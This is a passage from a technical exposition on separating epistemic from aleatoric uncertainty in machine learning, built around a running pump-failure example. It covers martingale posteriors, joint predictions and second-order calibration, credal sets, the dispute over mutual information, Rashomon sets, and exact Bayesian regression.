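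In case B, the first imaginary pump fails in half of the runs, raising the forecast to 0.82, and survives in the other half, lowering it to 0.18. With further draws, the forecast approaches 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half. These values and their shares match the two plausible predictors and their original weights. In case A, the forecast stays at 0.5 in every run.

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem guarantees this result for forecasts that follow Bayes' rule. Fong and colleagues demonstrated it with ten observations from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. With a standard normal prior for the mean, the posterior is centred on 1.84 and has a variance of 1/11. They extended the original data many times, each time with a thousand imaginary observations, and the resulting estimates followed almost the same distribution.

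They then drop the requirement that the forecasts come from a prior, and need only a rule for updating forecasts that makes the rate settle. One sufficient condition, stated in *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025), is that the next forecast, averaged over the possible outcomes, equals the current one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, which gives the method its name. Case B satisfies the condition because 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5.

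The standard example is the Bayesian bootstrap, which forecasts each new observation by drawing at random from those already in the record, real and imaginary. After five of ten pumps fail, it gives the next, imaginary pump a failure probability of 5/10. If that pump fails, the next forecast is 6/11. Different runs settle at different failure rates, with a variance of about 0.023. Bayes' rule gave a variance of about 0.019 for the same data when it started with equal weight on every rate from 0 to 1.

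A forecaster can get a distribution over predictors without stating a prior, but the choice of updating rule then influences the result as a prior would. If two pumps have been observed and both failed, the Bayesian bootstrap forecasts failure with certainty. Every imaginary pump then fails and every run ends at a rate of 1, so the runs show no ignorance after only two observations. Fong and colleagues use more elaborate rules and point to practical gains, including simulation without the slow sampling methods of conventional Bayesian computation. They leave open how the framework behaves under misspecification. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) extends the approach to grouping similar observations.

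### Why decisions need joint predictions

Suppose an owner needs one pump in each of two years and wants as many as possible to last the year. A pump of a familiar design has a known 0.5 probability of lasting. A new design has a success rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The marginal prediction for any one pump is therefore 0.5 under either design. Buying the familiar design twice yields 1.00 expected successes, and so does buying the new design twice regardless of how the first pump performs.

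The owner can do better by trying the new design first, keeping it after a success and switching after a failure. The first year yields 0.5. With probability 0.5 the pump succeeds, and the next one then succeeds with probability 0.82. With probability 0.5 it fails, and the familiar design then succeeds with probability 0.5. The total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16.

If the new design is of type A, the same plan yields 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.00, so trying the design gains nothing. In case B, the gain of 0.16 equals the variance between the predictors. This is because the plan gains P(1,1) − P(1) × 0.5, and P(1) is 0.5, so the gain is P(1,1) − P(1)², which is that variance.

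*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a more extreme version with many rounds. All but one of K options succeed half the time, and the last either always succeeds or always fails. The best plan is to try the last option first, because one trial shows which it is. Someone who has only the marginal predictions can't tell the K options apart and needs an average number of trials proportional to K to find the best one.

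Dependence can matter even when there is no second round. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a user and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. Users are equally likely to be one of two types. The first type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the second type is the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each please one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5. Averaged over the types, the chance of success is 0.5 for films 1 and 2 and 0.62 for films 3 and 4. A service that ranks films one at a time therefore recommends films 3 and 4, and the user dislikes both with probability above 0.1, even though almost every user would enjoy either film 1 or film 2.

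Wen and colleagues also prove that joint information matters even to a forecaster scored only on marginal predictions, if the forecaster updates step by step and can't reread old data. After one failure, the right forecast is 0.5 in case A and 0.82 in case B, so a forecaster who had kept only the number 0.5 could not tell which to give. To come within ε nats of the best total score, the forecaster must retain all but ε nats of the information that past data hold about the coming outcomes jointly.

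### Two theorems about decisions

Osband and colleagues generalise these examples in two theorems about log loss. The marginal log loss is the surprise of a single outcome under the forecast, and the joint log loss is the surprise of a set of outcomes taken together.

According to the first theorem, a forecaster can have the lowest possible marginal log loss and still decide no better than chance. The proof constructs a suitable problem. Suppose an even number τ of pumps will either all fail or all survive, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The forecaster bets "fail" or "survive" on every pump, and receives

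1 − (share of bets that are right − share that are wrong)².

The reward is highest, at 1, when exactly half of the bets are right. Betting "fail" on half the pumps and "survive" on the other half guarantees this. A forecaster who multiplies the correct marginal predictions treats the pumps as independent, so every pattern of bets seems to have the same expected reward, 1 − 1/τ. The forecaster therefore picks a pattern at random, which does earn 1 − 1/τ on average. This is 0.5 with two pumps and 0.9 with ten, so in this construction doing "no better than chance" is a serious loss only when there are few outcomes. The theorem also proves only that marginal predictions are inadequate for some decisions. They are sufficient for many others, including any single bet on a single pump.

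The second theorem applies to every decision problem in which the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the action and the outcomes that the joint prediction covers. If the forecaster chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its joint prediction, its expected reward falls short of the best achievable by at most √(2D), where D is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of that prediction from the one that the exact posterior gives. D is the part of the joint log loss that a perfect Bayesian calculation would have avoided.

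A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore limits the loss to 0.1, and one of 0.02 nats limits it to 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. "Low joint loss" here means low relative to the exact posterior, because random outcomes produce a high log loss for any forecaster. The exact posterior also inherits any fault in the prior or the model class, so a forecaster can match it perfectly and still make poor decisions.

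For repeated choices among K options, Wen and colleagues bound the total loss of a strategy that simulates future outcomes, estimates each option's success rate from them, and picks the option with the highest estimate. One term of the bound allows an average loss of K/√(2τ) per round, where τ is the number of outcomes per option that the forecaster predicts jointly. With two options and τ = 800, that term is 0.05. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the result offers little assurance to someone who can check only short joint predictions.

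### Scoring joint predictions

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so researchers compare methods by their joint log loss on test data. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) did this with artificial classification problems and found clear differences between methods on joint predictions of ten labels. Osband and colleagues later used the same benchmark and found that, after tuning, all the methods performed about equally well on single labels.

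The score is harder to use on real data. Wang, Sun and Grosse wrote in 2021 that joint scores add little information beyond marginal ones. Wen and colleagues answered that joint scores, unlike marginal ones, guarantee good decisions. Both can be right, because how much a joint score adds depends on the test inputs. Labels of randomly chosen photographs are nearly independent, so a test may need a huge batch to detect any dependence. Osband and colleagues solve this by filling a batch of ten with repetitions of two randomly chosen inputs.

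On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the repetitions carry copies of a single label. The main version repeats the same photograph exactly, and another version crops or flips it. Copying the label does little harm if people almost always agree about a photograph, as they usually do in such collections. It would be a mistake for an ambiguous drawing, because ten copies of one person's answer agree perfectly, and a forecaster would score best by treating the real division of opinion as ignorance. Separating ignorance from real disagreement requires independent answers to the same question.

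### Training on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) bases training on such answers. It starts from calibration, which requires forecasts to match frequencies. For example, half of the coins to which a model gives a 50% chance of heads should land heads. A calibrated model may still be far from each coin's true probability of heads, because it could forecast 50% either for coins it recognises as fair or for coins with opposite biases that it can't tell apart.

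Second-order calibration also requires the model to report a variance for each input, equal to the variance of the true probabilities across all the inputs that the model treats alike. Suppose half of all pump batches come from a factory with a failure rate of 0.9 and half from one with a rate of 0.1, and the model can't distinguish the two. A second-order calibrated model gives each batch a forecast of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16. If every batch instead had a failure rate of 0.5, it would give the same forecast with a variance of 0.

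The variance now describes differences between batches. Some batches have a rate of 0.9 and others 0.1, so an analyst can check the reported variance against actual batches. In the Bayesian view, the predictors 0.9 and 0.1 are two hypotheses about one design, and only one is true.

The method is to collect two independent answers to each question and train a network to predict both, scoring it by the usual log loss. The network predicts the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Johnson and colleagues compare this to copying from a neighbour, which helps only a student who doesn't know the material. If the network's first forecast already equals the true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't help it predict the second.

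Their central theorem states that the two kinds of calibration are equivalent. If a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense, then its forecast for a single answer, together with the covariance between the two answers, is second-order calibrated. Conversely, each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs. The variance for an answer y is

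V(y) = P(y) × [P(second answer is y, given that the first is y) − P(y)].

In case B this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, and in case A it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The formula is the earlier identity in another form, since P(1) times the second forecast is P(1,1).

The variance V limits how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. For a calibrated model, at most a fraction β of forecasts are off by √(V/β) or more. With β = 0.05 and V = 0.0005, at least 95% of forecasts are within 0.1 of the true probability. With V = 0.16, the distance is 1.79, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The guarantee applies to a population of inputs, so it doesn't establish whether the forecast for a particular batch is close.

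Calibration is an assumption, and training doesn't ensure it. For yes-or-no answers, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct a badly calibrated model using separate data with two answers per input, without assumptions about the true probabilities. Earlier work had proved that useful guarantees of this kind are impossible with only one answer per input.

### Results with ambiguous images

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each category. They first trained every model on a related set with three labels per photograph, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and validation and the other half for testing. The large number of labels let them compare each model's estimated variance with its actual squared error. In a harder version,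 they added categories and scrambled the central pixels so that the networks would miss more of the pattern.

Each value in the table is a sum over the categories, averaged over eight training runs. The calibration error measures how far the estimated variance is from the squared error among photographs with similar estimates.

| Method | Estimated variance | Squared error | Calibration error | Harder: estimated variance | Harder: squared error | Harder: calibration error |
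|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| SNGP, with an approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

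The ensemble's error almost tripled between the two versions, but its estimate stayed the same because its members agreed on poor forecasts. The SNGP network trained on pairs estimated its own error almost exactly in both versions, and on the original task it labelled photographs as accurately as the ensemble (94.9%). Its advantage came from scoring the two labels jointly, not from extra labels, since the competing methods trained on the same two labels as separate examples.

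The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and second-order calibration gives no guarantee for photographs from a different collection. The networks also sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which no mixture of predictors can explain, as with the box of two pumps. Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage negative variances.

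They also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. In a calibrated model, the ratio of P(y) to the forecast for y after seeing y once limits how often the model produces statements that could never be true answers. For example, at most 5% of statements with a ratio of 0.95 are false. This limit mostly held. In rare cases the ratio exceeded 1, sometimes by a factor of ten thousand or more, usually when the first statement was garbled. Calibration over all possible pairs of sentences is evidently much harder than over ten categories.

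### Higher-order calibration

Two answers give only the mean and variance of the true probabilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to the whole distribution. A model that returns a second-order distribution is higher-order calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same distribution, the true probabilities follow it. The model's aleatoric term then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and its epistemic term equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the mean. This holds without assumptions about how the data arise, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantees require the model class to contain the truth.

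Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. If the X-ray images are ambiguous, two doctors who judge each image independently will produce the four combinations of yes and no equally often. If half of the images clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't, the doctors will always agree. With only one opinion per image, both situations produce an even mixture of yes and no, and no amount of data can distinguish the two situations unless the model learns to tell the images apart.

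With k answers per input, an analyst can test a weaker property, called kth-order calibration, by comparing predicted and observed sets of k answers. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and Johnson and colleagues use k = 2. The upper bound on the distance from full higher-order calibration shrinks with 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers per input. Two answers are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty when it is measured as p(1 − p), which involves only p and p². Entropy involves a logarithm and needs more than two, as in the earlier example of two forecasters with identical predictions for pairs.

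Ahdritz and colleagues also use an existing network instead of training a new one. They group inputs by the network's forecasts and record the sets of answers that occur in each group. On CIFAR-10H, with 100 groups, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, with a significant benefit beyond k = 2. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from unusual angles or in close-up. People found these images easy, but the network had learned them poorly. The images with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear, and people disagreed about them.

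### The cost of repeated answers

The number of inputs needed for this calibration grows with the number of possible sets of answers. For yes-or-no questions, there are only k + 1 possible sets of k answers. For ten categories, there are 55 possible sets of two answers and 92,378 possible sets of ten, and the theoretical requirement applies within every group of inputs. Ahdritz and colleagues accept that the number of inputs needed may be prohibitive when there are many labels.

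Some questions can be answered only once. An analyst can ask another person to label a photograph, and can query a large model many times when training a smaller one to imitate it, but a patient's illness takes only one course. Pumps are an intermediate case. The outcomes of two pumps with the same description count as two answers to the same question, but matching pumps become rarer as the description gets more detailed.

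The answers must also be independent given the input. Suppose an X-ray image is so ambiguous that each doctor says yes with probability 0.5, but the second doctor copies the first one's opinion in a fifth of cases. Both then say yes with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the formula gives a variance of 0.05 when the correct value is zero. Shared training or a shared mistake among annotators could have a similar effect.

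Even for photographs, paying for a second answer to an old question leaves less money for new questions, which help a network learn the pattern. Second answers help measure how much of that pattern the network has missed. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide the budget.

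## The set view: plausible predictors without weights

Proponents of the set view keep every plausible predictor but decline to say how credible each one is. They think the evidence in case B doesn't support the 50% forecast. Isaac Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) was an early philosophical defence of this position. In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi says that a person can see clearly what the evidence shows and still judge that any exact probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Peter Walley worked out the mathematics in his 1991 book, and several machine learning groups have since taken up the idea.

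### Why equal weights are not ignorance

A Bayesian who knew nothing about the pumps might put equal weight on every failure rate from 0 to 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman recall Ronald Fisher's objection that not knowing the chances of two events differs from knowing that the chances are equal. A second-order distribution can express that difference, but equal weight on every rate is still a definite belief. It implies a 0.10 probability that fewer than a tenth of the pumps fail, and someone who knows nothing about the pumps has no grounds for that number.

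The probabilities that equal weights give also depend on how one describes the unknown quantity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a cube whose side is between 1 and 2 metres. Equal weight on every length gives a probability of 0.5 that the side is shorter than 1.5 metres. But the cube's volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres, and a side of 1.5 metres means a volume of 3.375, so equal weight on every volume gives a probability of 0.34. Bayesian statisticians have designed priors that avoid this inconsistency. The best known, which Harold Jeffreys proposed, puts extra weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. It still gives a definite probability, about 0.20, that fewer than a tenth of the pumps fail.

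Sets avoid the problem because adding a candidate weakens the knowledge the set represents but leaves the other candidates as they were. With a probability distribution, raising one candidate's probability requires lowering that of others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore consider sets better suited to representing ignorance. For a set of n candidates, a common measure of this ignorance is ln n, which is zero for a single candidate and grows with the set.

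### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone considers admissible, with no weights on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. In case B, failure has a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.9, and so does survival. The interval between them is 0.8 wide, and proponents of this view take that width as the epistemic uncertainty. In case A, both bounds are 0.5, so the width is zero.

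Walley interpreted the bounds as prices. A forecaster in case B would pay up to £0.10 for a ticket that pays £1 if the pump fails, would sell the ticket for £0.90 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. De Finetti's betting argument assumes that a person would buy and sell at the same price. Without that assumption, a forecaster can avoid a guaranteed loss without an exact probability, as long as the bounds are consistent with one another.

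The bounds don't fully describe the set. The pair {0.1, 0.9} and the full range from 0.1 to 0.9 have the same bounds, but only the range contains 0.5. Many authors require credal sets to include every weighted average of their members, which turns the pair into the range.

A probability box extends the idea to a quantity such as a pump's lifetime. It sets lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure by each date. If the yearly chance of failure stays at either 0.1 or 0.9, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.9 after one year, 0.19 and 0.99 after two, and 0.271 and 0.999 after three. The box contains every lifetime distribution within these bounds, including many that neither predictor would give.

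With three or more outcomes, each has its own interval, and no single width describes the whole set. Manchingal's thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), uses a more general measure, non-specificity, to compare neural networks, including one that puts weight on groups of categories as well as on single ones. Manchingal illustrates such groups with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are hidden. If the die is fair, an observer can put a weight of 1/6 on each visible face but only a joint weight of 1/3 on the hidden pair. If the observer assumes nothing about how that weight divides, the probability of a 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3.

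Non-specificity multiplies the weight on each group by the logarithm of the group's size and adds the results. For the die it is (1/3) × ln 2 = 0.231 nats, because groups of one contribute nothing. For the range in case B, the weights are 0.1 on failure, 0.1 on survival and 0.8 on "either", so the non-specificity is 0.8 × ln 2 = 0.555 nats. In case A it is zero. On a collection of small photographs, Manchingal found that entropy was strongly linked to a network's confidence in its answer, while non-specificity was almost uncorrelated with that confidence.

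### The dispute over mutual information

Several researchers who favour sets have also criticised the usual Bayesian measure. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists axioms that a good measure should satisfy. Epistemic uncertainty should never be negative. It should be zero when all the weight is on one predictor and highest for the uniform distribution, which puts equal weight on every predictor. It should not fall when the weights spread outwards around the same mean, and it should not change when the whole distribution shifts without changing shape. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise when the distribution shifts towards even odds.

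Mutual information violates the axiom about the uniform distribution. For failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean forecast is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The predictors' average entropy is exactly 0.5 nats, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats. It is higher in case B, at 0.368 nats, even though a forecaster who has narrowed the failure rate to two values seems to know more than one who has ruled out nothing.

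Mutual information also violates the axiom about shifts. The forecasts 0.4 and 0.6, equally weighted, have a mutual information of 0.020 nats. Moving both down by 0.4 gives 0 and 0.2, which are just as far apart, but the mutual information rises to 0.075 nats. Wimmer and colleagues compare uniform distributions over 0.3 to 0.7 and over 0.45 to 0.85, and report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure should be about 0.043 bits, so their example does violate the axiom, but by much less than reported.

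The paper also mistakenly claims that mutual information violates the axiom about spreading. Its example replaces equal weights on 0.45 and 0.95 with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. This moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. Spreading the forecasts around a fixed mean cannot reduce mutual information. Because entropy is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that such a spread can only lower the average entropy within predictors, while the total entropy stays the same. In slides for a talk on the paper, Wimmer and colleagues presented only the uniform distribution and the shift as paradoxes.

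Two of the axioms also conflict. One requires a measure to rise when the weights spread out without changing the mean, and the other requires it to be highest for the uniform distribution. Moving each failure rate p in the uniform distribution to 1 with probability p, and to 0 otherwise, is such a spread, and it leaves equal weights on 0 and 1. The first axiom therefore requires a higher value for this result than for the uniform distribution, which contradicts the second. A measure can satisfy both only if the first axiom allows ties.

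*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacements based on scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to the outcome. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected penalty the forecaster can achieve, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected penalty for someone who knows the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Epistemic uncertainty is again mutual information if the penalty is logarithmic, and it is the variance between predictors if the penalty is squared. Both are calculated for each label and summed. Another type of replacement measures the average distance the weights would have to move to all end up on a single predictor.

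| Weights on the failure rate | Mutual information | Variance (one label) | Distance to one predictor | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on 0.5 (case A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal on 0.1 and 0.9 (case B) | 0.368 | 0.160 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal on 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 1 |

Variance and distance don't change when the distribution shifts, so they don't have that fault. But like mutual information, they rank the uniform distribution below case B. Only the interval width ranks the uniform distribution higher, because it ignores the weights.

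The choice between variance and mutual information made little difference in practice. Sale and colleagues tested how well each separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, scoring it by the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For networks trained on photographs of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, variance scored 0.882 and mutual information 0.895. For networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the scores were 0.761 and 0.760. Measuring uncertainty separately for each label was the main practical gain, because it can guide data collection. For one medical scan, uncertainty was low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could label more examples of just those two.

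Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the two kinds of uncertainty together. Under the uniform distribution, 72% of the total is attributed to chance, although a forecaster who knows nothing can't tell how much of it is chance. The same problem appeared in their experiments, where they trained ensembles of ten networks on a photograph collection and scaled the results so that the maximum was 1. The aleatoric (chance) term fell from 0.71 with 1% of the training data to 0.05 with all of it. The randomness in the photographs had not changed, so most of the 0.71 was due to ignorance.

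A Bayesian can reply that mutual information measures how much the forecaster would learn from one outcome, not ignorance in general, and that the ranking in the table is right by that standard. Observing one pump reveals the failure rate if it must be either 0 or 1, but reveals little if the rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster with the uniform distribution still has more to learn in the long run, and mutual information reflects this when it is computed over enough outcomes. Ten pumps provide 0.854 nats on average under the uniform distribution, while no number of pumps can provide more than 0.693 in case B.

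Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Their strongest complaint depends on the assumption that the uniform distribution represents complete ignorance, which proponents of the set view reject. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that this axiom is controversial in statistics and decision theory. The complaint is therefore more persuasive as an argument against representing ignorance by weights than for replacing one function of the weights with another.

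### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Without weights, a set of predictors needs another way to learn from data. If nine of ten pumps fail, the 0.9 predictor assigns that result a probability 43 million times as high as the 0.1 predictor does, so a Bayesian would move almost all the weight to 0.9. The unweighted set keeps both predictors, and its width stays at 0.8, until someone applies a rule for excluding members.

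When outcomes contain no randomness, one mistake is enough to exclude a predictor, as in query by committee. The predictors that remain form the version space, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe learning with it as a case in which all uncertainty is epistemic. With noisy data, every predictor makes mistakes, so analysts keep a Rashomon set, which contains every predictor whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

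The tolerance largely determines how much the plausible predictors disagree. Suppose half the pumps on record have failed and the loss is the average surprise per pump. The best predictor then gives a failure probability of 0.5. For each tolerance, the table shows the range of failure probabilities allowed and how many times more probable the record is under the best predictor than under a predictor at the edge of that range.

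| Tolerance (nats per pump) | Failure probabilities kept | Width | Ratio with 10 pumps | Ratio with 1,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.478 to 0.522 | 0.045 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.430 to 0.570 | 0.141 | 1.11 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.287 to 0.713 | 0.426 | 2.7 | about 10⁴³ |

If an owner replaces any design with a failure probability above 0.55, the predictors agree on the decision only at the lowest tolerance. The range is also as wide for ten pumps as for a thousand, so a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance doesn't measure ignorance from limited data. To measure that, an analyst has to lower the tolerance as records accumulate. One option is to keep every predictor that gives the whole record at least a tenth of the probability the best predictor gives it. The range is then 0.196 to 0.804 after ten pumps and 0.466 to 0.534 after a thousand.

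Predictive multiplicity occurs when predictors in a Rashomon set give conflicting answers about the same case. Suppose the best predictor makes 10 mistakes on 100 loan applications, and the tolerance allows 11. A rival could correct all 10 mistakes and make 11 new ones, which would change 21 decisions. Nine such rivals with different mistakes could together contradict the best predictor on all 100 applications. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of decisions that any one rival changes, here 21%, and "ambiguity" is the share that at least one rival changes, here 100%.

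These figures are upper limits, and the actual numbers depend on which rivals the model class contains. A tolerance of zero would hardly lower these limits, because rivals with exactly 10 mistakes could still change 20 decisions each and all 100 together. When the best predictor is more accurate, each rival can change fewer decisions. If the best predictor made only 2 mistakes and the tolerance allowed rivals up to 3, no rival could change more than 5 decisions.

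### Where the set comes from

A forecaster can also build a credal set from a set of priors, updating each by Bayes' rule. This fails if the priors are too varied. Suppose the initial weight on the 0.9 predictor can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. After nine failures in ten pumps, the updated weight can still be any number in that range, because a sufficiently extreme prior can produce any of them. Critics have argued that complete ignorance of this kind makes learning impossible.

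Walley's solution was to limit the strength of the priors. In his model, each prior counts for as much as s imaginary pumps, and the priors differ only in how many of those pumps failed. After k failures among n real pumps, the forecast ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any data, 0.417 to 0.583 after five failures in ten, and 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 in a thousand. After two failures in two, it is 0.5 to 1, whereas the Bayesian bootstrap gives failure a probability of 1. The range represents ignorance before any data and narrows as data accumulate, but its width depends on s, which the data can't determine.

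For neural networks, the set usually consists of whatever predictors a training method produces, as in an ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues compared two such methods on handwritten digits, using 1% of the training data. Ten separately trained networks had a mutual information of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ten variants drawn from around a single trained network had 0.766. Measured epistemic uncertainty can therefore depend heavily on the method used to collect the predictors. Using only five variants lowered the second figure to 0.583, although the number of predictors mattered little in most other settings.

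The interval width is especially sensitive to unusual members. If 99 predictors give the pump a failure probability of 0.5 and one gives 0.9, the width is 0.4, while the variance with equal weights is only 0.0016. The width is appropriate if the lone forecast reflects a real pattern, but badly misleading if that predictor's training went wrong. Adding members can widen the interval but never narrow it. If forecasts are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average width is 0.67 for five forecasts and 0.96 for fifty.

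*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the set view to text classification. Five small predictors estimate, for example, whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the lowest and highest estimates form an interval. But the system bases its final classification on the mean of the five estimates and scores epistemic uncertainty by their variance, both of which give the predictors equal weight. In one version of the system, this score had a correlation of 0.25 with errors on restaurant reviews, against 0.20 for an ordinary ensemble. These results are weak evidence about the interval, because the score doesn't use it.

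### Choosing when the members disagree

A forecaster with an exact probability can choose the action with the lowest expected cost, but a credal set may leave several acceptable actions. Suppose a pump failure costs its owner £100. The owner can do nothing, pay £21 for a repair contract that reduces the cost of a failure to £40, or pay £40 for a spare pump that prevents any further loss.

| Action | Expected cost at 0.1 | Expected cost at 0.4 | Expected cost at 0.9 |
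|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £10 | £40 | £90 |
| Repair contract | £25 | £37 | £57 |
| Spare pump | £40 | £40 | £40 |

A cautious rule called Γ-maximin selects the action with the best worst case, which is the spare pump. The most pessimistic predictor alone determines the choice. If the only options were to do nothing or to buy a spare for £89, the rule would still select the spare. That would save £1 if the 0.9 predictor is right, but cost £79 more than doing nothing if the 0.1 predictor is right.

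Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows any action that is best according to at least one member of the set. With the pair {0.1, 0.9}, it allows doing nothing and buying the spare. With the full range, it also allows the repair contract, which is best at 0.4, so the result depends on whether the set includes averages of its members. A more permissive rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some other action is better according to every member. It allows all three actions in both cases. Levi accepted that his rule often leaves several options and let the person choose among them on other grounds, such as caution.

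Critics of imprecise probabilities object that such choices can be foolish in combination. Suppose someone offers the owner a ticket that wins £15 if the pump fails and loses £10 if it survives, and then a second ticket that wins £15 if the pump survives and loses £10 if it fails. The first has an expected loss of £7.50 at a failure probability of 0.1, and the second has the same expected loss at 0.9. An owner who follows Γ-maximin and considers each ticket separately refuses both, and so gives up the certain gain of £5 from holding the pair. Levi's rule permits the same two refusals. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one ticket, since the first is worth taking above 0.4 and the second below 0.6. The owner can avoid the mistake by deciding on both tickets together, but must know about the second offer before refusing the first.

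## Methods that produce several plausible predictors

For a few simple models, a formula gives the exact spread of all the plausible predictors. For neural networks, researchers produce a small set of predictors by varying the training data, the random start of training, which units are active, or the weights. They then run every predictor on the same input and measure disagreement with the variance or entropy split, or with the range of the forecasts.

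### Models with an exact answer

Suppose the temperature of a pump's bearing is y = a + bx + noise, where y is in degrees above or below the manufacturer's figure and x is the load above or below normal. The noise has variance 1. Before any tests, a and b each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every pair (a, b) is a predictor, because it gives a distribution of temperatures for each load. An engineer then tests four pumps at x = −1 and four at x = 1.

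*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the general formula for the posterior of such a model. The formula simplifies here because the loads balance. The eight tests add 8 to the precision (one divided by the variance) of each of a and b, and the prior adds 1, so each has a posterior variance of 1/9. The variance between the lines at load x is therefore (1 + x²)/9.

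| Load x | Variance between lines | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 11.22 | 1 | 12.22 |

The plausible lines nearly agree in the range where the engineer has tested pumps and spread apart outside that range. Testing eighty pumps instead of eight would cut the variance between lines at x = 3 from 1.11 to 0.12, while the noise variance would stay at 1.

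The formula uses the loads but not the temperatures, so the engineer could calculate the spread before measuring any temperatures. The spread would be the same even if the temperatures clearly followed a curve. It is exact only for someone who is sure that the relationship is a straight line.

A Gaussian process replaces the assumption of a straight line with the weaker assumption that similar loads give similar temperatures. Suppose the true temperatures at two loads a distance d apart have a prior covariance of exp(−d²/2), and the engineer takes one reading, at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.25. The variance between plausible functions at distance d from the reading is then 1 − exp(−d²)/1.25. This is 0.20 at the reading, 0.71 at a distance of 1 and 0.985 at a distance of 2. It levels off at the prior variance of 1, whereas the spread of the straight lines grows without limit. How quickly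 the variance rises depends on the assumed covariance. Exact calculation becomes slow with large datasets, because doubling the number of readings multiplies the work by about eight.

### Resampling the data

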